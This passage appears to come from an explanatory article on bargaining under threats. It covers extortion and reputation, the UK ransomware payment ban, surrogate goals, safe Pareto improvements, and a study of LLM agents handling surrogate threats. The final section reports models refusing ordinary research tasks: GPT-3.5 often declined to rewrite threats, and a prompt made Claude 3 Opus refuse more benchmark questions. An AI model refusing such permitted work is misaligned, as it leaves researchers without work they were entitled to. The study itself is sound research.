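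In one of the post's examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma would each get 1 if both always cooperated. But each thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each *u*, where

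*u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*).

Each therefore gets about 0.77. Because their standards are self-serving, each loses almost a quarter of what they could have had, but they still cooperate about 77% of the time.

The procedure assumes that the players can condition their behaviour on one another's strategies, which real bargainers can rarely see. It also doesn't settle which outcome to choose if several are equally defensible. For example, it allows one player to do very well at the expense of another that always cooperates and considers that fair.

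### Who else is watching

A known policy of refusal may not protect a victim if the extortionist has other targets. In Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a single extortionist with many potential victims may hope that one of them resists, because carrying out the threat shows the rest that he is serious. Suppose a racketeer demands 500 dollars from each of twenty shopkeepers and threatens to burn the storeroom of anyone who refuses, and each fire costs him 100 dollars. If one refuses and he burns her storeroom, he can collect 9,500 dollars from the other nineteen. He therefore has a reason to threaten her even if he is certain she won't pay.

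The incentives reverse when many extortionists face one target. A government that pays one group of hostage-takers invites others to try, so it has good reason to refuse even when refusing does serious harm. A hostage-taker with no other targets gains little by showing that he keeps his word. If there are many extortionists and many targets, both sides want a tough reputation, and Armstrong expects that several stable patterns of behaviour are possible. With only one of each, as with the superpowers in the Cold War, he thinks the result depends heavily on the people involved.

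Armstrong contrasts extortion with what he calls brinkmanship, in which someone threatens to wreck a mutually beneficial deal unless he gets better terms. A reputation for carrying out such threats puts off future partners, who can deal with someone else. That makes unfair terms easier to refuse. Readers objected that a dominant buyer such as Walmart can profit from a reputation for rejecting reasonable prices. Armstrong replied that this is closer to extortion, because a supplier with no other customers can't walk away.

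A reputation for toughness can also be hard to maintain. Ekmekci and Zhang (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, model negotiators who may or may not have a justified claim. Those with justified claims never back down, and the others can imitate them by holding out. One negotiator can also issue an ultimatum that sends the dispute to court or to war if the other refuses to give in. Having this option can hurt that negotiator. Someone with a justified claim would use it at the first opportunity, so each day without an ultimatum makes his claim look less likely to be justified.

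The model also suggests that a firm commitment to resist ultimatums has mixed effects. A country that joins a defence alliance may deter aggressors who are bluffing, but it also commits itself to fighting those who are not, so conflict may become more frequent overall.

### Laws against paying

If all twenty shopkeepers refused together, carrying out the threat against one would not persuade the others to pay. But each would rather pay than lose her storeroom, so they may need a law to keep them all refusing. A state can punish people who pay, or it can make payment harder, as Italy did in 1991 by freezing the assets of kidnap victims. A freeze takes away some of the means to pay, whereas a victim who faces only a fine can still decide that the ransom is worth it.

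The United Kingdom plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware demands. Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment from the owner. The Cabinet Office announced the ban on 3 December 2026 in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. It would apply to hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that the ban is also expected to cover payments to criminals who threaten to publish stolen data without disabling any computers.

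The measures are not yet law but would go into the National Security Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*, the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban. Eastern Eye reports that organisations covered by the ban could face fines or other sanctions if they pay. Other businesses could still pay, because the government thought banning payments by all private companies would be disproportionate.

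Support for the ban rests largely on predictions rather than measurements of its effect on attacks. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents to the government's consultation backed the ban, 68% expected it to reduce the money reaching criminals and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covers.

The effect may not be large, because a gang that doesn't check whom it is attacking can't respond to a victim's policy. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a workshop of 38 specialists and officials in early 2025, some of whom thought that most attackers take whatever opportunities they find and do not single out British targets. They estimated that the UK accounts for less than a tenth of ransomware victims worldwide.

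Ransomware can also remain profitable when most victims refuse to pay. An attacker usually pays for the attack before he knows whether the victim will pay. If each attack cost 1,000 dollars and he demanded 50,000, he would make money as long as more than one victim in fifty paid. Help Net Security cites an estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that fewer than 30% of victims worldwide paid in 2025, the lowest share on record. Those who did still paid about 820 million dollars in total. If a ban on payments covers only some organisations, critics expect gangs to attack the others.

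When the ban doesn't deter attackers, the organisations that obey it will suffer the harm. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might* gives the example of a hospital that can't reach its patients' records. An exemption for emergencies would help that hospital, but it would also show criminals where a threat might still work. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether to allow exemptions.

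A ban also gives victims who do pay a reason to hide it from the police, even though the attacker has learned that he can make money from them. The Cabinet Office already thinks that many serious cases go unreported, although more than 300 businesses reported attacks voluntarily in the past year. Under the new plans, medium and large businesses would have to report an attack within 72 hours and disclose any payment. An earlier proposal would have made businesses outside the ban notify the government before they paid, but Infosecurity Magazine points out that the December announcement did not mention it. The reporting rules would give the government better figures on attacks, but an organisation that broke the ban would have to incriminate itself to be counted in the figures on payments.

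## Diverting threats to harmless targets

When a policy of refusal fails to deter a threat, the victim suffers the harm. A surrogate goal changes what the threatener destroys if he fails, without changing his chances of success. An agent that adopts one comes to care about something harmless as much as about what it originally valued, so threateners can target the harmless thing instead.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the center, a research group concerned with preventing suffering. Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goals".

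### A sphere of platinum

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives an example in which Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Before he does, she changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice pays, she loses the same amount of money as before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, the only result is a platinum sphere, and she is still alive. People can't easily change their goals this way, but the designer of an AI system might be able to build in such a goal from the start.

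Alice must give in to threats about the sphere as often as she would to death threats, or Bob will go back to threatening her life. He must also believe that her goals have changed. That may be hard to arrange, because once she really hates the sphere, she has a reason to keep her hatred secret. If Bob thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life and she will respond as she would have before, so she is no worse off.

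Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs so that the surrogate goal wouldn't interfere with the rest of Alice's life. Alice could also care about the sphere only when somebody makes it to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trade. Bob also shouldn't be able to threaten her original and surrogate goals with a single act. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both. Even if the goals are unrelated, he might threaten both to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore suggests that Alice should hate larger spheres more, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger sphere instead.

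Finally, threatening Alice should remain about as attractive as before. Making spheres is legal and killing is not, so her new goal might invite more extortion. If it instead made threats less profitable, extortionists might punish her by harming what she originally cared about, in order to discourage such changes.

This balance is hard to strike when threateners differ. Suppose a shop owner's rivals threaten to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking her unless she pays them 200. Her surrogate goal is to stop them from burning 100 dollars of their own money. Either threat is worth making if she pays more than one time in three. But a rival who owns a newspaper can run the advertisements for 20 dollars, so he still threatens to run them. If she cared as much about the burning of 20 dollars, he might switch, but all her other rivals could then profit from threatening to burn 20 dollars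 if she paid just over one time in eleven. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this problem for threateners who know their own costs when the victim doesn't.

Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar scheme independently, expected it to fail because the changed agent would have a reason to change its goals again. Alice now dreads the sphere, so she would want a second surrogate goal to protect her from threats about it. Baumann replies that she could commit to making no further changes. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, since it could follow a policy of treating threats about the sphere as serious.

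### A demand game played by delegates

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalize this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever the outcome would have been without it.

In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or yield, and each can raise an army or not. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

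| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia yields, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia yields, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| demands, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| yields, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| demands, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| yields, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two parliaments leave the decision to expert delegates, whose judgment they trust more than their own. An army is worth having whatever the other side does, so both delegates will raise one. It is much harder to predict whether they will demand the desert. If both demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

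The parliaments can instead tell their delegates not to raise an army and to treat a clash between two demands made without armies as if it were as bad as the war. For example, they could pay the delegates according to the third column of the next table.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates pursue without armies | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
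| both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gains 4, and in the other three cases nothing changes. Neither parliament has to estimate how likely each case is. This matters because a country that expects the other to yield might reject a fixed settlement of 1 each.

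Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would lose 5. A parliament can tell its delegate to play the unarmed game if the other parliament has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country can get at most 0 against such a demand, so matching instructions are a Nash equilibrium if each country would average at least 0 with free delegates. The instructions require commitments that can respond to other commitments, as smart contracts can.

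The argument rests on two assumptions about the delegates:

- They never choose an action if another would be better for them whatever the other side did, and removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
- Once nobody can remove any more actions in this way, they play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names or the payoffs use a different scale.

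Delegates who looked up every game in the same rulebook would satisfy both assumptions. But the first can fail if delegates can make their own commitments or will meet repeatedly, and the second can fail if what the options are called affects their choices. For instance, a delegate might find it easier to make a demand when no soldiers are involved. In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates have no interests that conflict with their country's.

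Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether these assumptions allow a safe improvement is NP-complete, even with two players. The task is to search the full game for a copy of the reduced game in which every outcome is at least as good for every player as the one it replaces. If the players have *m* actions between them and *l* remain after elimination, the search takes on the order of *m*^*l* steps, so it is manageable when few actions remain.

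The task becomes easy if delegates can choose meaningless tokens, which the countries then translate into real actions or lotteries. The countries can keep every efficient outcome and replace the others. But safe improvements can't achieve every gain that benefits both sides on average. Suppose two delegates would reach (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half. Switching to a certain 3 each would raise both sides' averages from 2 to 3, but no safe improvement can do this, because whichever side would have received 4 would lose.

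### Agreeing on an improvement

The countries might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose they could replace the war with either an equal division or a peaceful annexation by Aliceland. Their dispute over which to choose could go wrong like the original one. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, provided that nobody could safely improve on it. The annexation would disappoint Bobbesia but would still avoid the war.

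In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask what players can secure without agreeing on an improvement in advance. Here the players do form expectations about one another. Each submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. A program that "renegotiates" first computes the outcome the default programs would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, they switch to one that is better for both players.

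Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each prefers to submit a program that renegotiates. Under similar conditions, each is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could get in an efficient outcome. Players who act on these preferences are therefore guaranteed at least this payoff, but renegotiation can't guarantee them more. If the two countries must have armies, for example, the efficient outcomes give each of them between 0 and 2. Renegotiation guarantees each country 0 instead of −3, which rules out the full loss from war but does little to determine who gets the oil.

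### The temptation to resist more

Making defeat harmless gives the people it protects less reason to give in. One critic describes a caravan that commits to treating toy guns like real ones. Anyone hit by a toy will lie down as if dead until the robbery is over, and the crew will surrender to toys as often as to real guns. Bandits can then bring toys. But the merchant who sends the caravan no longer fears for his crew, so he wants them to resist every time. If the bandits foresee this, they will bring real guns, and a crew trained to resist will get shot.

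The demand game has the same weakness. Without armies, Aliceland really gets 1 or 2 if it demands the desert and 0 or 1 if it yields. The parliament would therefore want its delegate to demand the desert every time, although that would have been reckless with armies. If Bobbesia had expected Aliceland to yield, it would now do worse than in the original game, and it might prefer to keep its army.

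Defenders reply that the merchant should commit to leaving the crew's behaviour alone. An agent that changes its goals will make all its later decisions with the new goals, so it won't want to resist more. Two people could also send lawyers to negotiate and pay them only according to the substituted payoffs, which would give the lawyers a reason to ignore pleas to be tougher. But a client who knows that failure will be harmless may hire a more aggressive lawyer to begin with. Over time, institutions that use tougher AI negotiators could displace those that don't.

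A reputation for honouring toy guns might protect the merchant, since bandits could save their real guns for other caravans. The bandits can probably find out whether he has made the commitment, but it is much harder to know whether his crew resists more than it would have if nobody had thought of toy guns.

Toys may also attract more bandits because attacking them takes fewer resources. The caravan can insist that a toy attack take almost as many resources as a real one, but the toy attack must still take slightly fewer to give the bandits a reason to switch. This difference makes robbery slightly more attractive, so the merchant is no longer certain to be better off.

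### Promises that others can check

Advanced AI systems might be able to verify one another's goals by reading their code. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that this ability could also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more tempting. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead studies promises whose breach others can detect by watching the players' actions, such as a promise not to use certain weapons.

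Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments to games played with tokens. They start from a game of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, but the second would always rather swerve than concede. Before driving, each driver privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the two notes determine what both must do.

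| Notes | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs with tokens | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | the second concedes and receives 3 from the first |
| only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | the second concedes and receives 5 from the first |
| both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | the second concedes and receives 4 from the first |

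Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Nobody loses, and the drivers' real payoffs keep their old pattern, so neither has a new reason to dare. This avoids the caravan's problem but doesn't prevent every crash. The drivers must still make binding promises, though nobody needs to verify what they care about.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that a promise to destroy money can make an improvement possible. Sometimes the only way to help one player also helps the other, which would change the pattern of payoffs unless the second player destroyed the excess. If the players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens, improvements exist in almost every game where the players aren't just competing over a fixed total. In tests on randomly generated games, these additions, and payments in particular, made improvements larger and much more common.

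### Tests with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on the rumours. The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to each kind of threat.

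Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, came much closer to the desired behaviour, as did a three-step procedure. In this procedure, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as the corresponding ordinary one. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model for this step. Finally, the model decides how to respond in a fresh copy of the conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in.

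A further test used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether the models had begun to care about burning money in general. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for the simple prompt when the model couldn't reason before answering. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions.

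The models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 scenarios were usable for the three-step procedure. Some models initially never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, so the researchers adjusted the prompts to vary their behaviour. No threatener took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to target it. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be.
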